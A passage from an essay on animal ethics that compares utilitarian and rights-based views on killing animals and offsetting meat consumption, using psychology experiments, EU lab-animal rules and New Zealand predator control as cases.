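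Thomson (1990), an American philosopher best known for defending people's rights, comes close to the slogan in a brief aside. She thinks that animals have no claim on us not to kill them, and that killing one chicken to save five would be permissible. But she also thinks that, other things being equal, hurting an animal is worse than hurting an adult human, because the human can think past the pain to what comes afterwards and the animal cannot. Her view therefore permits the vet's painless killing but might not permit a serum that required an hour of agony. Killoren and Streiffer (2022) say in *Three and a half ways to a hybrid view in animal ethics* that a person with views like these could be a utilitarian about animals' deaths but not about their suffering.

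Anyone who applies different rules to people and animals has to say what separates the two groups. Killoren and Streiffer consider autonomy (the capacity to run one's own life) and the capacity for deep commitments, and find weaknesses in both. Infants and some people with severe brain damage lack autonomy, so a rule based on it would leave them as unprotected as the hens. A rule based on membership in the human species would protect them, but Singer's principle of equal consideration rules that out.

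Korsgaard thinks it is inconsistent to treat people as inviolable while adding up animals' interests. When a person pursues something that is good for her, she expects others to respect it, partly because she is a creature for whom things can go well or badly. A hen is also such a creature, so what is good for the hen has the same claim to respect. A defender of the slogan can answer the charge by insisting that only autonomy earns this protection, but that brings back the problem of infants, who are not autonomous.

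Tom Regan, the animal rights philosopher who argued with Singer about factory farming, rejects both killings. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, compares the utilitarian's idea of an individual to a cup. The liquid may be sweet or bitter, and its sweetness has value, but the cup has none. He argues that utilitarians likewise treat a hen as a receptacle, valuing the pleasure in her but not the hen herself. Regan believes that individuals have a value of their own, which is equal in all who have it and does not depend on their usefulness to anybody. This value gives each of them a right to respectful treatment, which no benefit to others can justify violating.

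Regan's main example is his imaginary Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and bad-tempered but wants to go on living. Her nephew will inherit her money and plans to give a large part of it to a children's hospital, but he can't do so unless he gets it soon. Her doctor is willing to help him kill her, and they are very unlikely to be caught. Many children would benefit and hardly anyone would miss her. Regan concludes that a utilitarian must call the murder a duty.

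Regan's rights do not clearly extend to every animal. Killoren and Streiffer note that in his 1983 book he gives them to all normal mammals over a year old, but allows that utilitarianism might be suitable for animals that can feel but have no unified life of their own. These rights would therefore protect an adult pig from being killed by the vet, but it is unclear whether they would protect a hen.

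McMahan thinks that an individual's moral status comes in degrees, depending on its mental capacities, and that the constraint against harming it grows stronger as its status rises. In his view, a large enough benefit could justify killing even a person, though he expects that this would hardly ever happen in practice. Warren, in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, similarly holds that animals have rights, but that people may override them for reasons that would not justify overriding a person's. Surveys by Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, suggest that graded constraints like these fit most people's judgments better than Nozick's slogan does.

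The table applies these positions to a painless killing. All the pigs have equally good lives ahead of them, and so do all the people.

| Position | Kill one pig to save five pigs | Kill one pig to save one person | Kill one person to save five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict utilitarianism | Required | Required if the person would lose more | Required |
| Nozick's slogan | Permitted | Permitted if the person would lose more | Forbidden |
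| Thomson | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Regan | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| McMahan | Permitted if the gain outweighs a weak constraint | Permitted, for the same reason | Forbidden except in extreme cases |

Regan's answer about the pig and the person concerns killing, not rescue. In his 1983 book, he accepted that people in an overloaded lifeboat should throw a dog overboard rather than one of themselves, because the dog would lose less by dying.

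The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers another way to favour people. Sebo (2019) explains in *How to Count Animals review* that one of Kagan's formulas multiplies an individual's well-being by its degree of moral status. Pigs all have the same status, so the weighting doesn't affect a choice between one pig and five, but it strengthens the case for choosing a person over a pig. Someone who uses this formula still adds everything up, but she is no longer a strict utilitarian because she has given up equal consideration.

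Without such a weight, the strict utilitarian's exchange rate works in both directions. Suppose a pig has ten years left at half the best quality a pig can have, and a person has forty years left at a quality of 0.8. With Rethink Priorities' median for pigs, the losses are

one pig: 0.515 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.6 years

one person: 0.8 × 40 = 32 years

A strict utilitarian should kill twelve pigs to save the person, but not thirteen. By the same calculation, she should kill the person to save thirteen pigs. Counting the family's grief and the public's alarm would raise the number, perhaps by a great deal, but she should still kill the person if it would save enough pigs.

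### A loss is always a loss to someone

Utilitarians have a good answer to Regan's comparison with a cup. Chappell, in *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, agrees that it would be a mistake to treat two people's interests as interchangeable, like a $20 bill and two tens. A utilitarian can instead value each individual's happiness as a separate good. A vet who thinks this way regrets the death of a particular hen as a loss that nothing can repair, including the cure of five others, but she still judges that five such deaths would be worse.

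Korsgaard (2022) objects to that last judgment. In *Precis of Fellow Creatures*, she calls goodness "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone, and likewise for what is bad. On this view, a hen's pain is bad because it is bad for the hen, rather than being a bad thing that happens to be located in her.

Adding up harms and benefits causes no difficulty within a single life. If the vet gives a hen a painful injection that saves four years of her life, the same hen suffers the pain and enjoys the years, so the exchange is good for her. Killing one healthy hen to cure five others is different, because she loses four years while each of the others keeps four. No hen gains the net sixteen years, just as no hen would have lost twenty if the vet had done nothing. Whether or not the vet acts, the worst that happens to any hen is losing four years.

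A utilitarian who says the five deaths are worse needs to say for whom. They are worse for the five, while the serum is worse for the sixth. Korsgaard argues that no single creature suffers all the losses, so it is unclear that one hen's loss plus another's is worse than either alone. If she is right, no one loses twenty years, and that figure cannot justify the killing.

Korsgaard accepts that it can be better to help more individuals. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she compares doing something good for Jack with doing something good for both Jack and Jill. Everyone prefers the second, and because nobody loses anything by it, we can explain that preference without adding goods together, even though it looks as if they add up. Adding becomes a problem when increasing the total requires taking something away from somebody. If Jack would enjoy Jill's car more than she does, giving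 it to him is better for Jack and worse for Jill, and Korsgaard sees no further sense in which it is better overall.

### Whether refusing to add leaves a reason to save five

The utilitarian can reply with a case in which nobody kills anyone. Two sheds are on fire, with one hen in the first and five in the second, and the farmer has time to open only one door. Almost everyone thinks he should open the second, but it is hard to see why if five deaths are no worse than one. In 1977 the philosopher John Taurek accepted that the larger number gives no reason to choose the larger group, and said he would toss a coin in such a choice between people.

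In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that critics who accuse utilitarians of ignoring individuals do so themselves. If each victim matters separately, each further death should make things worse. A person who cares no more about five victims than about one has in effect stopped caring about four of them. Chappell concludes that a view fully respects people's separateness only if it counts the torture of five people as five times as bad as the torture of one.

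Korsgaard's remark about Jack and Jill doesn't help the farmer, because some hen will burn whichever door he opens. Frances Kamm, T. M. Scanlon and other philosophers have looked for a way to favour the larger group without adding up a total. The farmer could match the lone hen's claim against the claim of one of the five. Those two claims balance, but four more hens still need him, and tossing a coin would ignore them.

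Matching works when everyone has the same amount to lose. But suppose the lone hen has four years left and each of the five has three years and eleven months. No single hen in the second shed has as strong a claim as the lone hen, so under strict matching the farmer would save her, even if the second shed held five thousand hens. To avoid this, he has to let several slightly smaller losses together outweigh a larger one, which is a form of adding. Some philosophers accept adding for losses of similar size but reject it for very unequal ones. On their view, no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death.

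The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who refuses to add up deaths at all. But it does not show that the vet should kill the healthy hen, because the vet would be harming an animal, whereas the farmer in the fire harms no one. Someone can agree that five deaths are worse than one, open the second door, and still refuse to make the serum, as McMahan would if the constraint protecting the hen were strong enough. To conclude that the vet should make the serum, a utilitarian also needs the premise that making the outcome better always justifies killing, and the fire case does not support that premise.

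The fire also doesn't show that losses add up exactly. The farmer needs to know only that five deaths are worse than one, not that they are five times as bad, whereas someone choosing between thirteen pigs and a human being needs the exact sum.

Korsgaard rejects adding up the good of different animals. She holds that nobody may sacrifice an animal simply because doing so would promote the good of others, so the vet may not kill one hen to save five, or to save a million. Many people who agree with her about five will find it much harder to agree about a million.

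### Eating meat and paying for it

Few people will have to choose whether to make the serum, but anyone with some money can cause some animals to die and pay to help others. This is called offsetting, by analogy with paying for trees to absorb the carbon from a flight.

Nautilus' *You Can Save More Animals by Donating $100 Than Going Vegan* (2022) reports that the average American eats about 30 farm animals a year, not counting seafood, and argues that a small donation can do more for animals than a change of diet. Suppose that a man eats 30 factory-farmed chickens a year and that each purchase adds one bird to production. Suppose also that a donation he can afford would keep 40 birds from being hatched into the same miserable conditions. Counting each bird that he adds as −1 and each that he spares as +1, his options come to

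| | No donation | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Eats chicken | −30 | +10 |
| Eats no chicken | 0 | +40 |

A strict utilitarian ranks eating chicken and donating above giving up chicken and keeping the money, because the first option scores +10 and the second scores 0. The same ranking holds for any diet, provided the donation prevents more animal deaths than the diet causes and the money would not have done more good elsewhere.

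She ranks donating while still eating chicken below donating and giving up chicken, because the donation spares 40 birds either way. To justify eating chicken, the man's pleasure would have to outweigh the suffering of 30 birds. The earlier estimate equated a meat chicken's suffering with about 78 hours of healthy human life, so 30 birds come to about 97 days. If each chicken gives him an extra hour of pleasure, he gains 30 hours in return.

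Offsetting differs from the vet's case. The vet could save the five hens only by killing the sixth, so killing it was right on the utilitarian count. Eating chicken does nothing to bring about the donation, so the donation cannot make the eating right. By the strict criterion, the man who offsets acts wrongly because he falls 30 short of the +40 he could have reached. The vegan who could have donated but didn't also acts wrongly, since he falls 40 short.

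A total of zero also has no special importance to a strict utilitarian, so he has no reason to stop donating once he has offset his diet. If another donation would spare 40 more birds, and the good it did them would outweigh what he gave up, he should make it, and so should a vegan who has nothing to offset. He should also send the money wherever it does the most good, even if that means helping shrimp or people instead of chickens.

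The man might reply that he can't manage both. If giving up meat would make him so miserable that he stopped donating, then +10 could be the best he can do, and offsetting would be right for him. That depends on his willpower, which he is badly placed to judge because liking chicken gives him a motive to underestimate it.

### How FarmKind calculates an offset

FarmKind, a donation platform for charities that help farmed animals, runs an online calculator for people who want to make this trade. Its *How we estimate the impact of donations* (2024) explains the method. FarmKind estimates how many animals farmers raise to feed an average adult meat-eater in six English-speaking countries. The count includes animals that die before slaughter, as more than a quarter of farmed shrimp do. For each kind of animal, FarmKind then estimates how much a charity must spend to do as much good as farming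 does harm. Because the measures of suffering are "directionally accurate at best", it adds a large margin for error.

FarmKind prices each species separately, so it doesn't have to decide how many shrimp equal a pig. The count is still incomplete because farmed animals eat other animals. FarmKind cites an estimate that feeding one pig kills 58 wild fish.

Most of the charities it recommends work mainly by reducing suffering, not by preventing deaths. Some press companies to treat chickens and pigs better, and one gives shrimp producers equipment that stuns the animals, so that they do not suffocate while conscious. By one estimate that FarmKind uses, chickens raised under a set of standards called the Better Chicken Commitment suffer about half as much as ordinary ones. To make up for 30 chickens, a donor therefore has to bring 60 others under the better standards:

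60 × 0.5 = 30 chickens' worth of suffering

All 90 birds still go to slaughter. For a hedonist who thinks the lives of factory-farmed chickens are bad, the offset is complete, because the harm lay in the suffering and not in the deaths. The same offset would not be enough for someone who ate 30 contented hens, each of whom lost several good years. Staying alive would have been worth much more to those hens than being spared a little discomfort.

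On the prior-existence view, the man in the example may have nothing to offset, since the chickens he causes to hatch do not count. He still has a reason to donate to a charity that gets hens out of cages, because those hens do count, as long as they will exist whatever he does.

### Objections to offsetting

The chickens that benefit from a donation are not the ones the donor ate. Someone who pays to remove the tonne of carbon dioxide from their flight can leave the air much as it would have been, so perhaps nobody is worse off. But thirty chickens that have already lived in a crowded shed don't benefit from better conditions in another one. FarmKind accepts this and describes donations as a form of reparations for animals that the donor can no longer help. For Regan and Korsgaard, reparations are not enough, because a benefit to one animal cannot justify a wrong to another. Regan also wrote,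 "You don't change unjust institutions by tidying them up," so he would object to the reforms as well.

A strict utilitarian doesn't care which chickens benefit. For other people, the objection is weaker if the donation reduces how many animals farmers raise. One of FarmKind's charities persuades institutions to serve plant-based meals on certain days. If a donation leads a canteen to buy 30 fewer chickens in the year that the donor eats 30, farmers raise as many chickens as if he had done neither, which is much closer to the carbon case.

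Critics also compare offsetting a diet with offsetting a murder. Suppose someone kills a stranger and then donates enough to charity to save two other people. Hardly anyone thinks the donation makes the murder acceptable. A strict utilitarian can agree, for the reason she gave about the chickens. The murderer could have made the same donation without killing anyone, and that would have been better. Aunt Bea's case is harder for the utilitarian because the nephew can get the money for the hospital only by killing his aunt. A meat-eater can donate without eating meat, so his case is like the murderer's.

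Even so, most people will dislike the result. If only these effects count, the murderer who saves two people produces a better total than a neighbour who harms nobody and gives nothing. The meat-eater who donates ranked above the vegan who doesn't for the same reason. The utilitarian can reply that she is ranking the actions of the murderer and the neighbour, not their characters, and that a man who has killed a stranger may well kill again. That is a good reason to fear and punish him, but it doesn't change the ranking of the totals.

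Offsetting could also lead to moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. The man in the example might feel free to eat more chicken once he has paid. But his donation spares 40 birds, so he would have to eat more than 40 chickens a year beyond his usual 30 before animals were worse off than if he had never donated. The greater danger is that talk of offsetting discourages other people from giving up meat.

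FarmKind ran into this objection in January 2026, when it launched a campaign called "Forget Veganuary". Veganuary encourages people to eat a vegan diet for January, while FarmKind recruited three competitive eaters to promote offsetting instead. Its website suggested that even they could help animals as much as a vegan does. The Animal Turn, a podcast about animals, accused FarmKind of "turning ethics into a receipt", and the head of Veganuary worried that the campaign would undermine the case for changing one's diet.

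FarmKind apologised for how it ran the campaign, including not showing Veganuary the website beforehand, but defended the idea. Its founders, who are both vegan, argue that most meat-eaters have settled views about their diet and are more open to persuasion about donating, and that the share of Americans who are vegan has hardly changed since 2012. They also doubt that anyone seriously thinking of giving up meat would be put off by one headline, though they admit they could be wrong.

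In the example, a new donor who would have eaten meat anyway spares 40 birds a year. Someone who would have given up meat, but now neither gives it up nor donates, adds 30. If both effects last equally long, the campaign helps chickens as long as it wins more than three such donors for every four people it discourages from giving up meat. By late January, FarmKind estimated that the campaign had raised between $16,692 and $59,262, or between 82 cents and $3.27 for each dollar spent, but nobody knows how many people it discouraged.

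## How people and institutions trade animal lives in practice

Psychologists have asked thousands of people whether they would kill one animal to save several, and most were more reluctant than the philosopher Shelly Kagan expected. Kagan suspects that most of us would calmly kill one rabbit to save five. He is one of several philosophers who have assumed that most people already accept Nozick's slogan of utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people.

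### Killing ten animals to save a hundred

*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the first, 905 Americans read about an outbreak of a rare virus. Some read that it would kill 100 pigs, and that the only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy pigs, which would die but would otherwise have lived. Others read the same story about people, pandas, dogs, squirrels or chimpanzees. Each participant read about only one species and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) through 4 (neither right nor wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). Participants then gave the smallest number of lives saved that would justify killing the ten, or answered that no number would.

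| Species | Average rating | "Never right" | Median number saved to justify killing ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

The participants' answers matched neither strict utilitarianism nor Nozick's slogan. They were far more willing to sacrifice pigs than people, but their average rating for pigs was barely on the permissive side of neutral, and the typical participant who could name a number wanted to save five pigs for each one killed. If all the individuals had equally good lives ahead of them, a strict utilitarian would answer 7 for every species and would need to save only 11 to justify killing ten. Someone who followed Nozick's slogan would give the same answers for animals but refuse to sacrifice people.

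Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply constraints to animals too, and that these constraints are weaker for species people value less. The gap between 65% and 25% counts against a simpler hierarchy they also considered, in which people may sacrifice pigs to save humans, but killing some pigs to save more pigs is just as wrong as killing some humans to save more humans.

An average of 4.85 doesn't show that any individual held a graded constraint, since a mix of 7s and 1s could produce a similar result. Kahane and Caviola acknowledge that some participants were near-absolutists and others close to utilitarian. The numbers in the last column are better evidence, because each comes from a person who would accept the killing for a large enough benefit but requires more than a utilitarian would. But 50 and 100 are round numbers, and the story had just mentioned 100, so the exact thresholds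 probably mean little.

The ranking of the animals is also weakly supported. Squirrels got the second-highest average rating among the animals, yet more participants said that killing was never right for squirrels than for any other animal. Among the animals, only the differences between pigs and dogs and between pigs and pandas were statistically significant.

### Why people mind less about animals

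People might accept more killing of animals because they mind the harm less, or because they care more about results when the victims are animals. To separate these explanations, Jaquet, Gouiran and Cova (2022), in *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals*, gave 124 participants pairs of dilemmas, a technique called process dissociation. In one pair, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving. She would hit an old woman in one version and several schoolchildren in the other. A person who objects to causing harm refuses to swerve in both versions, while a person who wants the smallest loss refuses only when swerving would hit the schoolchildren.

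Participants' aversion to harming the few was much weaker for animals than for people, by more than one standard deviation. Their desire to save the many was about the same for both.

Another of the studies added objects to the comparison. Its 603 participants rated killing or destroying ten things to save 100 of the same kind, and the ratings averaged 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for dogs and pigs, and 5.83 for paintings and chairs. Kahane and Caviola take the object ratings as a sign that people grant even objects very weak protections. Those ratings could also mean that people avoid the top of the scale whenever somebody destroys something, in which case part of the reluctance to kill pigs has nothing to do with what we owe them. That cannot explain all of the reluctance, though, because dogs and pigs still scored more than a point below paintings and chairs.

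How the researchers asked the question made a large difference. In one study they dropped the vaccine story and asked only whether it would be right to kill 10 individuals to save 100.

| Choice | "Right" | "Never right, whatever the number saved" |
|---|---|---|
| Kill ten people to save 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Kill ten people to save 100 people | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Kill ten pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
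| Kill ten pigs to save 100 people | 83.8% | 14.8% |

These answers about pigs are much closer to Nozick's slogan, since participants were almost as willing to kill pigs to save other pigs as to save people. Kahane and Caviola suspect that a bare question provokes less emotion than a story. If so, the strength of a person's moral constraints depends partly on how vividly they picture the victims, which is a problem for anyone who relies on these intuitions to judge what animals are owed.

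The strict utilitarian would agree with the majority that ten people should not be killed to save 100 pigs, because by the earlier calculation one person's death is as great a loss as the deaths of between twelve and thirteen pigs. She would change her answer at 130 pigs, while more than four in five participants said that no number of pigs would be enough.

### Species or capacities

People might protect humans more strongly than animals because humans are cleverer or suffer more. The researchers tested this by reversing the usual differences. They asked 203 participants about killing ten individuals to save 100, where all were either puppies with an extremely high capacity for pleasure and pain or human patients who had permanently lost any capacity for either. Participants rated killing the patients as more wrong (3.10, against 3.80 for the puppies, with lower scores meaning more wrong).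 Effects on families aside, a hedonist would judge killing the puppies to be worse, because only the puppies would lose any future pleasure.

A similar study compared chimpanzees with severely impaired humans who had lower mental abilities than the chimpanzees. Participants again thought it worse to kill the humans. Their beliefs about intelligence and suffering explained only part of the gap, and Kahane and Caviola think the simplest explanation for the rest is membership of the human species.

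They also found that people who ranked humans above animals more strongly were somewhat more likely to hold racist and sexist attitudes, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. Children ranked humans above animals much less than adults did. Asked whom they would rescue, 61% of adults chose one person over 100 dogs, while 71% of children aged six to ten chose the dogs. Over a third of the children chose a single dog over a person. The children rated the abilities of dogs and people much as adults did, so they did know that people are cleverer. The difference may arise because older children start to notice the conflict between caring about animals and eating them, and settle it by caring less about animals.

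Kahane and Caviola think it would be premature for a utilitarian to use these results to dismiss the constraints altogether. The argument for doing so is that our intuitions about animals come from favouring our own group, which is a poor guide to moral truth. They reply that several influences shape these intuitions and that some may be relevant. They accept a weaker conclusion, that an unbiased person would see a considerably smaller moral difference between humans and animals.

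Even that conclusion does not favour utilitarianism over other views. The bias explains why people protect humans more than pigs, but that gap could be closed either by weakening the protection of humans until a doctor may kill one patient to save five, or by strengthening the protection of pigs, as Regan would. The experiments cannot show which of these changes is right.

Jaquet and colleagues studied 427 Americans and found no strong connection, in either direction, between willingness to sacrifice some for others and regard for animals. Participants who more often accepted harming one person to save several also tended to rank animals lower. But the people who ranked animals low were more likely to accept harms that made matters worse, such as swerving into schoolchildren, which suggests indifference to victims more than concern for the total. When the researchers used process dissociation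 to separate indifference from concern for the total, the link vanished on one measure of attitudes to animals and slightly reversed on another. Bentham and Singer both added up welfare across individuals and gave animals' interests equal consideration, but other people who accept one of these ideas often reject the other.

### A real choice between one mouse and five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied what people do when live animals seem to be at risk, rather than how they answer a questionnaire. At Ghent University in Belgium, they brought students one at a time into a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single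 mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the students learned this only afterwards.

Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read a description of the same situation, and 66% of them said they would press it. The students in the room were more likely to choose less total pain, although one might expect the sight of a live mouse to make people hesitate to harm it.

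Both groups had also answered ten dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Among the students who only imagined the mice, those who had approved of such sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button. For the students who faced real mice, approval did not significantly predict what they did, and neither did empathy for animals or any personality trait the researchers measured.

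This second finding drew the most criticism. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. They pooled the data, tested the difference directly, and found no significant effect. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this but replied that the experiment was too small for the test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The timing may also matter, because answers given in one sitting tend to agree more. The students who imagined the mice did so straight after the ten dilemmas, while the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later.

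Plunkett and Greene (2019) used a different measure, the difference between each student's ratings of the sacrifice and of the refusal to make it. They found a weak link with the students' real decisions, just short of the usual standard of significance, and concluded that the data give no strong evidence for a link and no evidence against one. Bostyn and Roets answered that subtracting the ratings loses information, because a student who rates both options highly gets the same score as one who rates both poorly. They still think that trolley dilemmas predict behaviour poorly, though a weak link remains quite possible on these data.

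The comparison between 84% and 66% is also questionable because the students may not have believed the shocks were real. Colman, Gold and Pulford raised this doubt in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, since such deceptions are well known. Only 12 students said they had been certain the shocks were fake, and leaving them out did not change the results. On average, though, the students had been 55% sure that no shock would come, and a student who suspects a trick has less reason to worry about the single mouse.

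Colman and colleagues had found the opposite pattern when children's meals were at stake. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. 80% of British participants did so, while 91% of those given a hypothetical version said they would. Among Chinese participants the figures were 49% and 73%. Bostyn and Roets replied that this choice was very different from the one in the mouse experiment, because the children were thousands of miles away and the experiment had provided the meals. They may be right, but then the mouse experiment does not show that people generally become more utilitarian when the stakes are real.

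Białek and colleagues (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas on other grounds. They argued that few of us will ever face such a choice, but we all judge people who do, and imaginary cases show how we judge them, and Bostyn and Roets agreed.

### When the same choice comes round again

The Ghent group later used real shocks and human volunteers. In the two studies in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas did predict behaviour, though only moderately. When participants faced the choice again after seeing the result of their first decision, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly.

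A strict utilitarian would shock the lone volunteer both times, unless a second shock hurt more than twice as much as a first. She can count the distress of feeling singled out, but not fairness itself. Participants gave many reasons that do not fit this calculation. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn quotes one who thought that the pair at least had each other, and another who left the outcome to fate to avoid being responsible for choosing a victim.

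This matters for anyone who wants to live by the calculation, because most decisions about animals recur. The next rat would lose just as much even if a person has just trapped ten and feels that rats have suffered enough this month, or that it is the neighbour's turn to deal with them.

### How regulators weigh harm to laboratory animals

Institutions can guard against such shifts by making the weighing part of a formal procedure, and medical research is the clearest case. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, has called the weighing of costs and benefits the "cornerstone" of the rules on animal experiments. Killoren and Streiffer cite this as a sign that Nozick's slogan already guides public policy.

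In the European Union, Directive 2010/63 sets out the steps. The Ghent mouse experiment did not have to go through them, because the researchers did not harm the mice. For a project that does harm animals, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The researchers state what the project is for and what benefit they expect.
2. They show that they cannot reach the goal without animals, that they will use as few as possible, and that they will hurt them as little as possible.
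3. The authority classifies the procedures as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery", which means that the animal stays under anaesthetic and never wakes.
4. The authority decides whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' pain, suffering and distress. This is the harm-benefit analysis.
5. It also decides whether to review the project afterwards. A review is compulsory if the project uses primates or severe procedures.

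A strict utilitarian would recognise much of this, especially the search for a less harmful alternative in the second step. She would object that the fourth step counts suffering but gives no separate weight to the years an animal loses. Under the Directive, killing an animal solely for its tissues does not even count as a procedure. In this respect the Directive is closer to Bentham's view than to a modern hedonist's. The Directive also covers vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not shrimp or insects.

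The Directive also sets limits that ordinary benefits cannot override. Except in special circumstances, it bans experiments on great apes and experiments that cause severe, lasting suffering that cannot be relieved. These bans look more like constraints, though a strict utilitarian could defend them as useful rules. The Directive fits well with Kahane and Caviola's suspicion that practices such as animal research, examined closely, often reflect graded constraints rather than utilitarianism for animals.

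In 1986, Patrick Bateson, a British scientist who studied animal behaviour, proposed a way to picture the decision whether to allow an animal experiment. The three axes of Bateson's cube represent how much the animals suffer, how good the research is, and how likely it is to bring a medical benefit. A regulator should refuse a project that combines great suffering with poor research and an unlikely benefit, and may approve one with little suffering, good research and a likely benefit.

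The cube keeps a committee from trading everything against everything. Excellent science, for instance, does not by itself excuse severe suffering. But it has no edge for the number of animals or the size of the benefit, and a strict utilitarian needs both. She would approve an experiment only if

probability of success × benefit if it succeeds > harm to the animals

and no other use of the money and staff would do more good.

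### Certain harms and uncertain benefits

Critics of animal research often object that the harms are certain while the benefits are speculative. Uncertainty alone does not defeat the utilitarian case for the research, since a utilitarian already multiplies the benefit by its probability, but nobody knows what that probability is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment will cause suffering equivalent to five years of healthy human life, and that a successful result would give patients 1,000 such years. The expected benefit equals the harm if the chance of success is 0.5%. A strict utilitarian should therefore approve the experiment if the chance is 2%, which gives an expected benefit of 20 years, and refuse it if the chance is 0.2%, which gives two. A committee reading a proposal probably cannot tell these two chances apart. The applicants are best placed to estimate them, but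 they want approval.

The benefit also has to depend on the experiment. If another laboratory would have found the same treatment two years later without using animals, the experiment only gets the treatment to patients two years sooner. A reviewer can learn little about this from an application's description of how many people have the disease.

Checking past projects could improve the estimates, but the Directive's compulsory reviews are of limited use here. They cover whether the project met its objectives, how many animals it used and how badly those animals suffered. A project to test a drug in mice can meet its objectives even if the drug never helps a patient. Someone who instead checked a few years later whether patients had benefited would count the animals' suffering in full but could miss part of the benefit, because basic research sometimes proves useful decades later in an unrelated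 field.

Ordinary people seem to apply something like a harm-benefit analysis, with different weights for different species. In another of the ten studies, 208 people on the Oxford campus heard about a medical research project that would cause 50 test subjects pain, but no lasting harm, to help thousands of the same species. The subjects were young pigs in half of the versions and human infants in the other half. Participants, who did not know the project was fictional, could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing it. They gave an average of 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs, and 38% wrote arguments for the infants' campaign, compared with 19% for the pigs'.

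### Killing predators to protect their prey

Conservation raises the same problem in the wild, where protecting some animals can mean killing others. New Zealand had almost no land mammals before people arrived, and many of its birds nest on the ground or cannot fly. Introduced rats, stoats and possums eat their eggs and chicks. The government aims to rid the country of these predators by 2050, mainly with traps and poison.

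Supporters of "compassionate conservation" object to programmes like this. Their first principle is to do no harm, and they hold that each wild animal matters as an individual, whether its species is native or introduced. Other conservationists answer that leaving the stoats alone also causes harm, because chicks die in their nests and species may disappear.

A strict utilitarian partly agrees with each side. She gives a stoat's pain the same weight as equal pain in a kiwi, regardless of which species arrived first. But she also counts a chick that dies because nobody killed the stoat, so she cannot treat leaving nature alone as harmless. She disagrees with most conservationists about why extinction is bad. She thinks the loss of a species matters because of how it affects sentient animals and people, including everyone who would have enjoyed the birds, and not because the species has value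 of its own.

A strict utilitarian would find it hard to calculate whether trapping stoats to protect chicks does more good than harm. Suppose a stoat eats ten chicks in a season. Killing it saves only one of them if the other nine would have starved or been eaten by another predator anyway. Stoats also eat rats, so trapping only the stoats may leave more rats to raid the nests. And if most wild animals have bad lives, saving chicks could increase suffering, which a utilitarian has to consider even if conservationists who care about species don't.

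How a programme should kill animals may be easier to assess than whether it should kill them at all. Suppose an island has 1,000 rats. Removing all of them means killing 1,000 once, while keeping their numbers down means killing 400 every year. After two and a half years, the yearly killing has caused as many deaths as complete removal would have, and it must continue. If the programme is going to kill rats anyway and complete removal is feasible, a strict utilitarian has a strong reason to prefer removal, provided that it doesn't use a much crueller poison or kill many other animals.

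The vaccine study is only a rough guide to what the public would accept here. Its participants typically wanted about five animals saved for each one killed, but the ten healthy pigs threatened nobody. A stoat in a nesting colony is the danger, so people may find it easier to kill. A strict utilitarian gives no weight to this difference, because the stoat cannot help what it eats and loses as much by dying as a harmless animal with the same life ahead of it.

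### What the choice costs the person who makes it

Committees approve deaths on paper, but somebody else usually has to kill the animals. In the mouse experiment, students who faced such a choice in person rated their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, and 59 gave the maximum rating. One student left after seeing the cages.

Bostyn and colleagues found that students who had approved of sacrifices in the imaginary dilemmas doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it. If they pressed the button, they also tended to press it sooner. Students with more empathy for animals felt worse, but they were no more or less likely to press the button.

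Laboratory technicians and animal shelter workers may face a much harder version of this choice. The animal really dies, they may have fed it for weeks, and they will have another to kill the next day. If the pattern among the students holds for them, those who care most about animals will kill as often as their colleagues but find it more distressing. A single 20-second choice cannot show whether that distress fades with practice or builds up over the years.

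A strict utilitarian has to count this distress, whereas the harm-benefit analysis in the Directive weighs only the harm to animals against the expected benefit. Counting the distress could change how a laboratory treats animals that are still healthy when an experiment ends. EU countries may allow laboratories to rehome these animals, which gives them more years to live and spares technicians from killing them.

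## What constant calculation demands of a person, and whether people keep it up

Laboratory technicians feel distress about the animals they kill. A strict utilitarian can feel a similar strain without working in a laboratory, because she also has to count the animals she could have helped and didn't.

### The price of a dinner

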